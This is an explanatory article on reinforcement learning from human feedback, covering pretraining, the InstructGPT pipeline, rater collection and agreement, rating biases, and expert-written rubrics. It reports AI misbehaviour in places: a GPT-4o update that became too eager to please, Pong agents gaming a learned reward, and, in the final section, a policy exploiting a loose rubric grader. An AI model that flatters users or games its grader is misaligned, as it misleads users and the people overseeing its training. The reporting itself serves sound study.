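# How user and expert feedback enters reinforcement learning from human feedback, and how this differs from pretraining

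## What a pretrained model has learned and what feedback adds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine learning system on people's judgements of its behaviour. These judgements can come from paid raters, subject experts, or the people who use the product. In a large language model, RLHF makes answers that people judge better more likely and answers they judge worse less likely. It follows a much larger first phase, pretraining, in which the model learns to predict existing text. RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT, whose developer, OpenAI, mentioned the method in the launch announcement.

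### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end of the text.

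Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, so that the tokens that really do come next in a huge collection of text receive high probability. The measure of error, or loss, is the negative log-probability of the actual next token. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the textbook by Lambert (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the loss as

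$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

averaged over the training texts, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Suppose a web page reads "The capital of France is Paris", and "Paris" is a single token. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.5 it adds 0.7, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6. The training algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller, and goes on to more text. Nobody has to grade anything, because the page itself supplies the right answer.

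Grammar, facts, the conventions of legal letters and the logic of computer programs all help in predicting the next token, so a model that becomes good at prediction learns a great deal about each. The model produced by pretraining is called the base model.

A base model can have learned the answer to a question and still respond uselessly. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong model from Meta, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with "George W. Bush", then went on to produce text about the governor of Florida, a convention on plant varieties, and the day of the week on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. A base model may also respond to a question with another question. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may write "What is the capital of Germany?", which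 is a sensible prediction because questions on the web often appear in lists.

OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-3, its base model of 2020. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, was liable to write more requests of the same kind. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, says in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is "very different" from safely doing what a user wants. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give examples in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments. When asked about the purpose of a list in a piece of code, it wrote four multiple-choice options. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the failures, and they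 add that GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time. So GPT-3 could answer it, but nothing in the next-token loss made it do so reliably. The loss also rewards predicting a myth when a web page repeats it, even though the myth is false.

Better prompting closes part of the gap between a pretrained model and one trained on feedback. Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, the version they had trained on human feedback, and raters preferred InstructGPT's output 85% of the time. When GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, raters still preferred InstructGPT's output 71% of the time.

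### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to take actions that earn higher rewards. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Nobody has a formula for scoring explanations of the moon landing, but most people can tell a better one from a worse one.

Researchers were learning rewards from such judgements before ChatGPT and similar models existed. In an early system called TAMER, people scored an agent's actions one by one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead had raters watch pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from Atari games and simulated robots, and pick the better clip. A neural network learned a reward from these choices, and the agent trained on that reward. People gave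 feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, which made the method practical. After 900 comparisons, given in under an hour, a simulated hopping robot could do repeated backflips, a task for which the researchers had no ready-made reward. In 2019, researchers applied the method to language models, first on narrow tasks such as summarising and continuing a text in a given style. OpenAI extended it to instructions of all kinds with InstructGPT in 2022, then trained ChatGPT with the same methods, with small changes in how it collected the data.

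### One prompt from start to finish

The InstructGPT recipe is simple enough to follow with a single prompt: "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year-old."

The base model tends to answer with more requests, so the first step is to train it on example answers. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers. This step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on text made up of a request followed by a good reply. As Lambert describes, usually only the reply's tokens count towards the loss, so the model learns to produce answers rather than imitate the people asking. Special markers separate the user's turn from the assistant's. After SFT, the model responds to the moon prompt with an explanation of the moon landing.

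The model can give many explanations because the program draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Suppose the program samples two answers. Answer A says that three astronauts flew to the Moon in a rocket and that two of them walked on its dusty ground. Answer B tells the same story and adds a paragraph on the descent engine. A rater reads both and marks A as better.

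That mark carries little information. It does not show which words made the difference or by how much A won, and A may be a poor answer that was compared with a worse one. But it does provide an example of what to avoid, which a contractor's demonstration answer does not. It also applies to the answer as a whole, whereas SFT works token by token.

Raters cannot read every answer that a model produces in training, so a second model, called the reward model, scores the answers instead. It usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. OpenAI trained its reward model on comparisons of answers to about 33,000 prompts. The model gives any prompt and answer a single number, the reward, which is higher for the kind of answer that raters prefer. Because the reward predicts the raters' judgments, it also reproduces their oversights.

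In the last step, the policy writes new answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. A penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model limits the change. OpenAI used about 31,000 customer prompts for this step, none with human labels. The rater who chose A over B never sees the new answers, and that choice affects the policy only through the reward model. Some later methods train the policy directly on the comparisons. Every answer depends on the weights being changed, so a preference for plain words about the Moon can alter how the model explains volcanoes.

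On-policy data consists of answers that the current version of the policy produced. The fresh answers in the last step are on-policy. Answers A and B were on-policy when the fine-tuned model produced them, but they go out of date as training changes the model. Lambert notes that work on preference data often uses "on-policy" more loosely, to include answers from the same edition of a model, such as the version just before preference training began. Answers from a very recent version are sometimes called near-policy.

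When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the real goal. In the game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless volleys. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the agent learns. InstructGPT is evidence that language models can need less of this ongoing feedback. Most of its comparisons involved answers from the supervised models, and only some involved answers from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

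Raters preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to that of GPT-3 with 175 billion. A separate group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, favoured InstructGPT over GPT-3 at about the same rate. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that the extra training took less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining, and describes the process as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had. Lambert holds a similar view of light training after pretraining, but thinks this view fits the most computation-heavy recent models less well. Much of the newer computation goes into reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so the growth in computation is weak evidence that human preferences themselves now teach models new skills.

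### What happens to a thumbs-up

A thumbs-up normally changes nothing in the conversation where the user gives it. The click goes into a log, and the model's weights stay fixed while the model is in service. A typed complaint such as "shorter, please" doesn't change the weights either, but it becomes part of the text that the model continues, so the next answer may well be shorter.

The company may later filter the log and use some of it in a training run, or it may only count the clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes both uses. Before a release, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, among other measures. For an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025, it also used thumbs data as an additional reward signal, and it withdrew that update within days because the model had become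 too eager to please. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, each with new training. At that pace, weeks or months could pass before a click was used in training, and it would be one of a great many.

Users also contribute prompts, even if they never rate a response. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions on a test page, where a recurring notice told them that OpenAI might train on their data. Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates, took no more than 200 prompts from any one user and filtered out personal information. Hired contractors, not the customers, judged the model's responses.

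### Raters, experts and users

Under this division of labour, a rater can miss problems that a user or an expert would notice. A rater is a person paid to judge answers by written instructions, and InstructGPT's team of about 40 had to work out from the prompt alone what the customer wanted. With the moon prompt, a rater can see that answer A uses simpler words, but the user, perhaps a parent, finds out whether the child understood it. Both may miss a wrong date or a muddled account of why the astronauts floated, which a historian of spaceflight or a physicist would catch. Missing an error is dangerous when the question is about a drug dose, so there a developer needs an expert, a person with professional knowledge of the subject, such as a physician.

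Papers also use "expert" to mean someone practised in judging or building models. The "expert testers" who tried out OpenAI's April 2025 update were model designers who knew the company's guidelines for model behaviour well. Christiano and colleagues call their raters "non-expert" in this sense, because most of the feedback came from contractors who did not know the simulated tasks or the algorithm. A report that experts preferred a model may therefore mean that doctors found its medical answers correct, or that experienced testers liked how it behaved.

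The people who write the rating instructions also influence what the model learns. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT learned their preferences as well as the raters', because they wrote the guidelines and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room.

### Human judgement among other signals

RLHF is now one part of post-training, which covers everything done to a model after pretraining. Lambert lists two other main parts. One is supervised fine-tuning, where the example answers now come largely from other models. The other is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program sets the reward, for example by checking the answer to a maths problem. In preference training, AI judges also do some of the comparing and scoring that human raters once did.

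OpenAI describes combining several reward signals in a single run: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published guidelines, and whether users like them. The relative weight of these signals shapes the resulting model, so adding one reduces the influence of the others. The final training stage of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, also combined signals, using automatic checks for reasoning problems and reward models for general preferences.

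## Collecting comparisons from paid raters

According to Lambert, most of the human comparisons used to train today's best-known language models come from professional raters. The developer first chooses prompts, samples answers from a model, writes instructions, and selects and trains the raters. The raters then judge the answers, the developer checks their judgements, and the comparisons arrive in batches. Companies publish little about this work, but OpenAI described its process for InstructGPT in unusual detail in 2022, so this section uses it as the main example, although models have changed a great deal since.

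### Prompts and answers

GPT-3's users seldom wrote plain instructions, so OpenAI first asked its raters to write some. They wrote any task they could think of, instructions with several worked examples, and tasks based on what people on the waiting list wanted to do. OpenAI trained a first model on this material, and customers who tried that model on the test page supplied the rest of the prompts. The final training set for the reward model had 26,584 prompts from customers and 6,623 from raters. About 46% asked for a new piece of text, such as a story or an advertisement, and 12% were open questions. More than 96% of the whole dataset was in English.

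The choice of prompts determines which situations raters see. InstructGPT sometimes accepted false premises, for example by discussing why it is important to eat socks after meditating. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too few prompts with false premises. A company with a popular product has far more conversations than raters can read, so it has to choose a sample. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this for conversations with the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta removes near-duplicates, takes no more than 3% of the conversations from any single character, and makes sure that at least 10% of the samples are opening turns.

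For each prompt, the developer then samples several answers, preferably from the model being trained or a close version of it (on-policy or near-policy), because models differ in phrasing and a judgement about one model's phrasing may be of little use for correcting another's. OpenAI sampled between four and nine answers per prompt.

### Instructions and raters

OpenAI's written instructions for the final evaluation of InstructGPT defined helpful, truthful and harmless answers and gave examples of each. A helpful answer doesn't ramble or assume that "football" means the American game. In borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. For most tasks, the instructions put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. While collecting the training data, however, OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness first.

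Small details in the instructions to raters can affect the model's behavior. OpenAI asked raters to reward answers that expressed uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues think this is partly why InstructGPT's answers to easy questions were sometimes hedged. Its answer to a question about what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed was that nobody could predict this accurately. OpenAI also dropped a question about whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because raters had to guess how someone might use the text. It asked about visible features instead, such as sexual content or insults to a protected group.

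A single question about overall quality leaves each rater to decide how much to weigh safety against helpfulness. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared this with asking about the two separately. It reports that raters agreed with each other 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall preference. With separate questions, they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety.

OpenAI chose its roughly 40 raters by testing candidates. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement with its researchers on each task. Researchers also scored their replies to delicate prompts out of seven. Because OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, it asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise offensive speech. Of the 19 raters who answered a voluntary survey, three quarters were under 35, and the largest national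 groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each.

Anthropic relied more on its raters' intuition. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), it largely let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that variety would make up for lighter checking. It selected raters for how well they wrote, on the theory that people who hold interesting conversations with a model also judge it well. Raters paid per task on one platform produced data much faster, while hourly pay on another made it easier to get very careful conversations.

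### Recording a judgement

A rating gives each answer its own score, for example from 1 to 5. A ranking puts the answers to one prompt in order. Lambert reports that developers usually train on rankings and keep any ratings as extra information. Two raters may agree that one account of the moon landing is better than another, yet one gives the better account a 3 and the other gives it a 5 because one rater is stricter. A ranking removes that difference, but it doesn't show whether all the answers were bad. OpenAI collected both by having raters score each answer from 1 to 7, tick boxes for faults such as invented facts, and then rank the whole set.

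When raters see only two answers, they usually mark how strongly they prefer one. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle so that raters don't have to choose arbitrarily between answers that are almost the same. An eight-point scale has no middle, so every judgement favours one answer and yields a usable pair.

The two designs can lead to much the same data, because Anthropic and OpenAI both removed the pairs that raters found hardest to separate. Anthropic used an eight-point scale but told raters to choose a button near the middle if the answers were equally good. It then discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest alike, regardless of strength. OpenAI encouraged ties and dropped the tied pairs before training.

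Showing more than two answers saves reading. Take four answers to the moon prompt from the previous section. A is short and clear, B adds a paragraph on the descent engine, C puts the landing in 1959, and D is a list of further requests. A rater who ranks them A, B, C, D has made six comparisons: A beats B, C and D; B beats C and D; and C beats D. In general, $K$ answers give

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

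pairs, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. To make the same six comparisons separately, the rater would have to read twelve answers instead of four.

However, the six pairs contain less information than six separate judgements. If the rater ranks A above B and B above C, A must also be above C. Six independent choices have 64 possible outcomes, but four answers can be ranked in only 24 orders. One mistake can also affect several pairs, since each answer appears in three of them. If the rater overlooks the wrong date and puts C first, that mistake reverses two pairs.

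OpenAI's 33,207 training prompts produced roughly ten times as many pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, fitting the training examples too closely and doing worse on new ones. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one training step solved the problem.

### Finished conversations and live chat

InstructGPT's raters judged answers to prompts that somebody else had written, while Anthropic's raters chatted with the model. At each turn they saw two answers and picked one, and the conversation continued from that answer. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, and raters could ask follow-up questions that no stored log would contain.

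The rater's choice also determines how the conversation continues. When Anthropic collected data on harmful behaviour, it asked raters to provoke the model and pick the *more* harmful answer, so those conversations grew steadily worse. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to let raters steer conversations mostly towards the better answer.

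Meta uses both methods. Its latest reward model in *CharacterFlywheel* predicted the rater's choice in 74.6% of pairs from finished conversations but only 65.0% of those from live chat. Nie and colleagues think live conversations vary more. Live chat also costs more, because the developer has to keep the models online for the raters. With finished conversations, a developer can give several raters the same task and compare their answers.

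In live chat, the person who writes the prompt also judges the answer. They know what they meant, whereas InstructGPT's raters had to skip prompts that were too unclear. But someone who has just stated an opinion may prefer the answer that agrees with it. Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, with asking whether a different person should therefore do the judging, and treats the question as open. Using a separate judge is simple for single prompts but impractical in a long live conversation, because someone has to choose an answer before the next turn.

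### How often raters agree

InstructGPT's training raters agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, give or take 1.5 points. Raters choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. The separate group of raters, who took no screening test, agreed on 77.3%. The screening test may have helped find people who notice offensive text, but these figures are no evidence that it increased agreement.

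Much of the disagreement comes from the task itself. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) also measured how often its own researchers agreed with each other. They agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs of summaries and about 80% of the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons.

Asking more people helps somewhat. In the summary project, a single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority view of three raters did so 77% of the time. This is roughly what we would expect if each pair had a better answer and everyone independently picked it 83% of the time. Two people would then agree in $0.83^2 + 0.17^2 \approx 72\%$ of cases, and a majority of three would agree with a fourth person in about 78%. If all the disagreement came from toss-ups, a majority would agree with the researchers no more often than one rater does. The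 gain therefore suggests that many disagreements are mistakes that other raters can correct.

OpenAI still had only one person judge most comparisons, to save money. Three judgements on one pair cost as much as one judgement on each of three pairs, and *CharacterFlywheel* found that a reward model can learn well even from conflicting labels. But with only one judgement per pair, the developer can't tell which pairs people disagree about.

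The standard way to audit raters is to mix in tasks that researchers have already judged carefully, known as golden labels, and see how well the raters match them. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found this hard to apply to live chat, where every conversation is different. They had raters review each other's conversations instead, but raters who chose difficult subjects got lower agreement scores because the better answer was harder to identify. Removing raters with low scores would have removed people doing the most demanding work. Being a good reviewer also didn't predict being a good conversation partner. Anthropic went back to spot-checking the raters' writing. When its researchers later judged about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time.

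### Length, format and other biases

Raters' random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but preferences that most raters share do not. Raters tend to choose longer answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found this in comparisons of clinical answers, where the longer answers were not safer. Lambert says an answer's opening words can also have an outsized influence on the choice. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews research in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Anthropic's raters often favoured answers with web links that didn't work, although Anthropic had warned them in their instructions that the model made links up.

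These effects can be small in the data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen answers were only slightly longer and warmer in tone than rejected ones, and that length alone could not separate the two groups. But other work in the same review shows that training can considerably amplify even slight differences.

A team can find such a bias by counting features in the chosen and rejected answers and comparing the totals. Meta does this for length, formatting, emojis and stock phrases such as "I feel like", and updates the list as its models change. When emoji use rose in one version of its character model, Meta adjusted the rating guidelines and the mix of data, and emoji use fell again.

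A difference in the counts doesn't prove that raters were wrong, since a longer answer may contain more useful information. In the original comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the answer written to be better was also the longer one 99.3% of the time, and human judges picked it in 66.9% of cases. To separate length from quality, the researchers brought back 12 of the judges for 300 further judgements, in which the best answer faced a weaker one that had been rewritten to be longer. They caution that even this test can't fully isolate length, because the rewriting may have changed the quality.

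Some teams limit the bias by matching the answers in each pair. Meta, for example, drops pairs in which the two answers differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model learns to predict raters' choices from other features. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (Bu et al., 2025) found that balancing lengths in the data made a reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted a longer answer. *BA-DPO* (2026) cites evidence that lists, markdown formatting and emojis distort training in a similar way, and that a preference for certain formats remains after a correction for length.

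### Buying comparisons in batches

Most developers buy comparisons from specialist companies such as Scale AI, which recruit and manage the raters. Lambert's book describes a small contract, worth about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers weekly batches over about six weeks. The two sides spend the first weeks sorting out misunderstandings about the instructions, and the developer should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones for poor quality. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should visibly improve the model.

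A developer has to book raters for popular subjects such as mathematics and programming weeks ahead, and can't always postpone the work if the model is late. If the training software isn't ready, the developer can't tell the vendor what to improve, and the comparisons become outdated as the model changes. A team new to this may spend the last weeks collecting judgements on answers from a model it no longer trusts. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on comparisons that are never used in a final model, and reports that some vendors delivered what they owed only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. This is one practitioner's account of a secretive market, and larger contracts can be very different.

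### HelpSteer3, an open dataset

Standard contracts for collecting comparisons often forbid the buyer to publish them, but the chip maker NVIDIA has released some of the largest recent collections of human preferences that anyone can use. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these collections, which contains 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. General prompts make up 46%, and the rest covers programming, science and 13 languages other than English. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software engineering for programming questions, and fluency for the other languages. They could use a search engine to check facts, but not a language model.

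NVIDIA had three to five raters judge each pair on a six-level scale, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. If any rater rejected both answers as invalid, the pair was removed. NVIDIA then averaged the three scores closest to one another and rounded the result. If five raters gave −2, −2, −1, 1 and 3, the published preference would be −2, and the scores of the two people who preferred the second answer would not count. If the closest three scores lay more than two points apart, NVIDIA dropped the pair.

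After this filtering, agreement reached a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Wang and colleagues credit careful recruitment and quality control, but also the filtering itself. Comparing this figure with InstructGPT's 72.6% therefore doesn't prove that the newer raters were better.

Under the guidelines, raters were to ignore length unless the answers were otherwise equal, and then to lean slightly towards the shorter one. Still, 31% of the short explanations raters wrote for their choices used a word such as "concise" or "detailed", though detail can be a fair reason to prefer an answer. The order in which the answers appeared made almost no difference on average.

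Two vendors supplied the raters. Scale AI's raters mostly called one answer clearly better, while Translated's raters, who handled the other languages, more often chose "slightly better". The vendors may have trained their raters differently, or the prompts in the other languages may have been easier, so that the answers differed less. "Better" may therefore not indicate the same strength of preference throughout the dataset.

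HelpSteer3 also has limits because it is meant for everyone to use. Its answers come from 17 models, most of them from 2024, so they are not on-policy for a developer training a new model. NVIDIA told raters to flag and skip every request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice.

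## Using the judgement of subject experts

An example in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how raters can misjudge answers that they cannot check. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate doctors should give a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The usual formula multiplies his base deficit, a measure of the acidity, by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. A rater with no medical training can confirm that the multiplication in an answer recommending 780 mEq is right, and may even think the better answer is worse because it calculates one number and then recommends another.

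Hiring more such raters would not help, because most of them would make the same mistake. Physicians would catch it more often, but they are scarce and expensive, so the developer has to decide how to use their time. Papers rarely report how many hours experts spent, so it is easier to compare what the experts have to produce and how many of the model's answers their work influences.

### Answers, comparisons and marked steps

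OpenAI worked with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors on an October 2025 update to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), their work included writing ideal answers to prompts about mental health, rating the safety of answers from different models, and analysing the models' answers.

Writing a full answer takes an expert a lot of time, and the answer covers only one prompt. Supervised fine-tuning relies on the model to apply what it learns from such answers to other prompts. Gunjal and colleagues found that a small model scored higher when answers were used to grade its attempts than when it was trained to reproduce them. They used HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations, for which physicians wrote some 48,000 grading criteria. They trained the model on about 3,500 of the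 conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. It scored 20.4% after training to reproduce expert answers. It scored 31.7% after training on grades from a second language model, which compared its attempts with a reference answer.

Experts can usually compare two answers in less time than they need to write one, and a reward model can apply their preferences to new answers. However, the comparison does not record the expert's reason. If a physician prefers an answer of 150 mEq to one of 780 mEq, the reward model could just as well learn that shorter answers are better, or answers with smaller numbers. Ruling out such explanations takes many more comparisons.

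Marking each step preserves more of the reason for an expert's judgement. In the bicarbonate answer, an expert would mark the formula and the multiplication as right, and the jump from the total deficit to the immediate dose as wrong. Training can then discourage that one step instead of the whole answer. But the expert has to judge every step, and the marks apply only to that solution. Gunjal and colleagues note that rewarding intermediate steps has improved models "at a significant annotation cost". Even when experts mark only the main parts of an answer, the number of judgements grows quickly. In *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of AI second opinions on patients, physicians scored the reasoning, the opinion and the final conclusion separately on the same eight criteria, giving at least 24 scores for one case.

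### How a rubric becomes a reward

With a rubric, the expert writes down the reasons in advance, as a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. Suppose the rubric for prompt $x$ has $k$ criteria. For an answer $y$, let $c_j(x, y)$ be 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and let $w_j$ be the weight of that criterion. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}.$$

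The formula can account for a dangerous omission if the criterion is worded so that an answer earns the points only by avoiding the omission. The table applies four of the seven criteria in the bicarbonate rubric to three invented answers. It uses the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used to add up criteria in training: 1.0 for essential points, 0.7 for important ones and 0.9 for pitfalls.

| Criterion | Weight | "Give 780 mEq now" | "The deficit is 780 mEq, but give 150 mEq first, because fast correction is risky" | "Ask a doctor" |
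|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out 780 mEq with the formula | 1.0 | met | met | not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | not met | met | not met |
| Explains why only part is given at first | 0.7 | not met | met | not met |
| Does not recommend the full amount without a warning | 0.9 | not met | met | met |
| Reward | | 1.0 / 3.6 = 0.28 | 3.6 / 3.6 = 1.00 | 0.9 / 3.6 = 0.25 |

The good answer scores much higher than the other two, but the dangerous answer scores slightly higher than the harmless refusal. A policy that has not yet found the good answer would learn to prefer the overdose. If the weight of the last criterion rises to 3, the dangerous answer scores 0.18 and the refusal 0.53, which may teach the policy to refuse. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that avoids both problems by subtracting points for a fault but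 giving none for avoiding it. With equal weights for the other three criteria and a penalty of 0.5, the dangerous answer scores −0.17, the refusal 0 and the good answer 1.

Deciding how many points to deduct for the omission requires medical judgement. GPT-4o wrote this rubric and originally gave the omission a weight of −1, compared with 5 for using the formula correctly.

Once the rubric exists, a language model can do the grading. It receives the conversation, a new answer and the numbered criteria, and returns a verdict and a short explanation for each criterion. Ordinary code then calculates the reward. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to a prompt at a time. At that rate, if training passes through 1,000 prompts five times, the grader scores 80,000 answers without any more work from the people who wrote the rubrics. The same rubrics can also be used to grade a later model's answers,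 as long as the prompts stay the same.

Good rubrics take a lot of work at the start. Mehta and colleagues describe the process at Surge AI, where an expert writes a prompt, a reference answer and a rubric of 10 to 40 criteria. A second expert reviews the rubric, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements. The first expert also tests each criterion by marking the reference answer by hand and checking that the grader agrees. The expert then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the grader's verdict changes too. One criterion, which required a poem to "avoid alliteration", failed because the grader counted "his heart" as alliteration. The fix was to specify repeated stressed consonants at the start of words.

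A developer could save most of this effort by using the same general criteria for every prompt, but *Health-SCORE* (2026) points out that such rubrics, though easy to scale, often miss errors that depend on the context. Gunjal and colleagues trained a policy with four general criteria, such as being correct and concise, and it did worse than one trained with a separate rubric for each prompt. A grader given only the criterion "Contains correct information" must already know that the right dose is 150 mEq.

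### What experts contributed to Rubrics as Rewards

Physicians wrote few of the rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards*. For the main medical experiment, GPT-4o wrote an average of 7.5 criteria for each of about 20,000 prompts. It based them on existing datasets' reference answers, which Gunjal and colleagues treated as a substitute for expert guidance. Physicians' own criteria were used mainly at the end, in the HealthBench test.

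The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, and its answers were graded by GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. The researchers compared two ways of combining the criteria. In explicit aggregation, the grader judges each criterion separately and code adds up the weights, as in the table. In implicit aggregation, the grader reads all the criteria and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation did best overall. Fixed criterion weights can be brittle, as the bicarbonate example suggests, but a single score doesn't show which criteria earned the reward.

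In the version presented at the 2026 ICLR conference, Gunjal and colleagues report that the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than training on the grader's 1-to-10 scores without a rubric. The gain is relative, so a score of 25% would become about 33%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7%.

A smaller experiment compared the physicians' rubrics with model-written ones on the same HealthBench prompts. Policies trained with physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, and those trained with model-written rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9%. That gap is too small to show that either kind is better. When the model wrote rubrics without reference answers, the score fell to 32.0%. This suggests that experts can sometimes leave the criteria to a model if it has a good answer to work from.

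The HealthBench gain is harder to interpret because GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards in training and graded the final test. A policy that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes would have scored well on both. The GPQA gain is more reliable evidence because multiple-choice questions have fixed answers.

### Training on expert-written rubrics

For *ComplexConstraints*, experts at Surge AI wrote all the rubrics. The prompts are long work requests with many conditions, mostly business writing and scheduling, so the experts drew more on knowledge of professional tasks than of medicine or law. Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, on roughly 900 prompts. On prompts kept out of training, the share of rubric criteria it met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. A model of the same family, about 60 times larger but without this training, met 73.9%.

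The trained model also improved on two tests that other teams designed, from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge. The researchers used neither test to choose training settings or to pick the best version of the model, and each test has its own grading procedure, so the model probably had not merely learned the habits of Surge's rubric writers. Some of the largest gains were on long conversations, although every training prompt was a single message.

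However, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from having experts write the rubrics, because no matching run used model-written rubrics for the same 900 prompts. Mehta and colleagues cite other work in which human rubrics were about 27 percentage points more accurate than model-written ones, but that work evaluated only the rubrics, not policies trained on them. They also ran the training only once, so the exact gains could change with another random start. All four authors work at Surge AI, which sells expert-written training data and has a commercial interest in the result. *Rubrics as Rewards* comes from Scale AI, another supplier of human data, and its small comparison found no advantage for human-written rubrics.

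### How a model exploits a loose criterion

Suppose the only criterion in the bicarbonate rubric were "discusses safe dosing". An answer that recommended 780 mEq could still earn the points by adding that doctors should always dose carefully. If some of the policy's sampled answers happen to contain such a sentence and the grader gives them more reward, training makes the sentence more common, without the policy having to plan it.

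Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often a training grader counts criteria as met when stronger models do not. Every 25 training steps, they had three stronger models recheck the same answers against the criteria that the training grader had newly begun to count as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader on medical prompts, all three rejected 39% of the new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weaker grader scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

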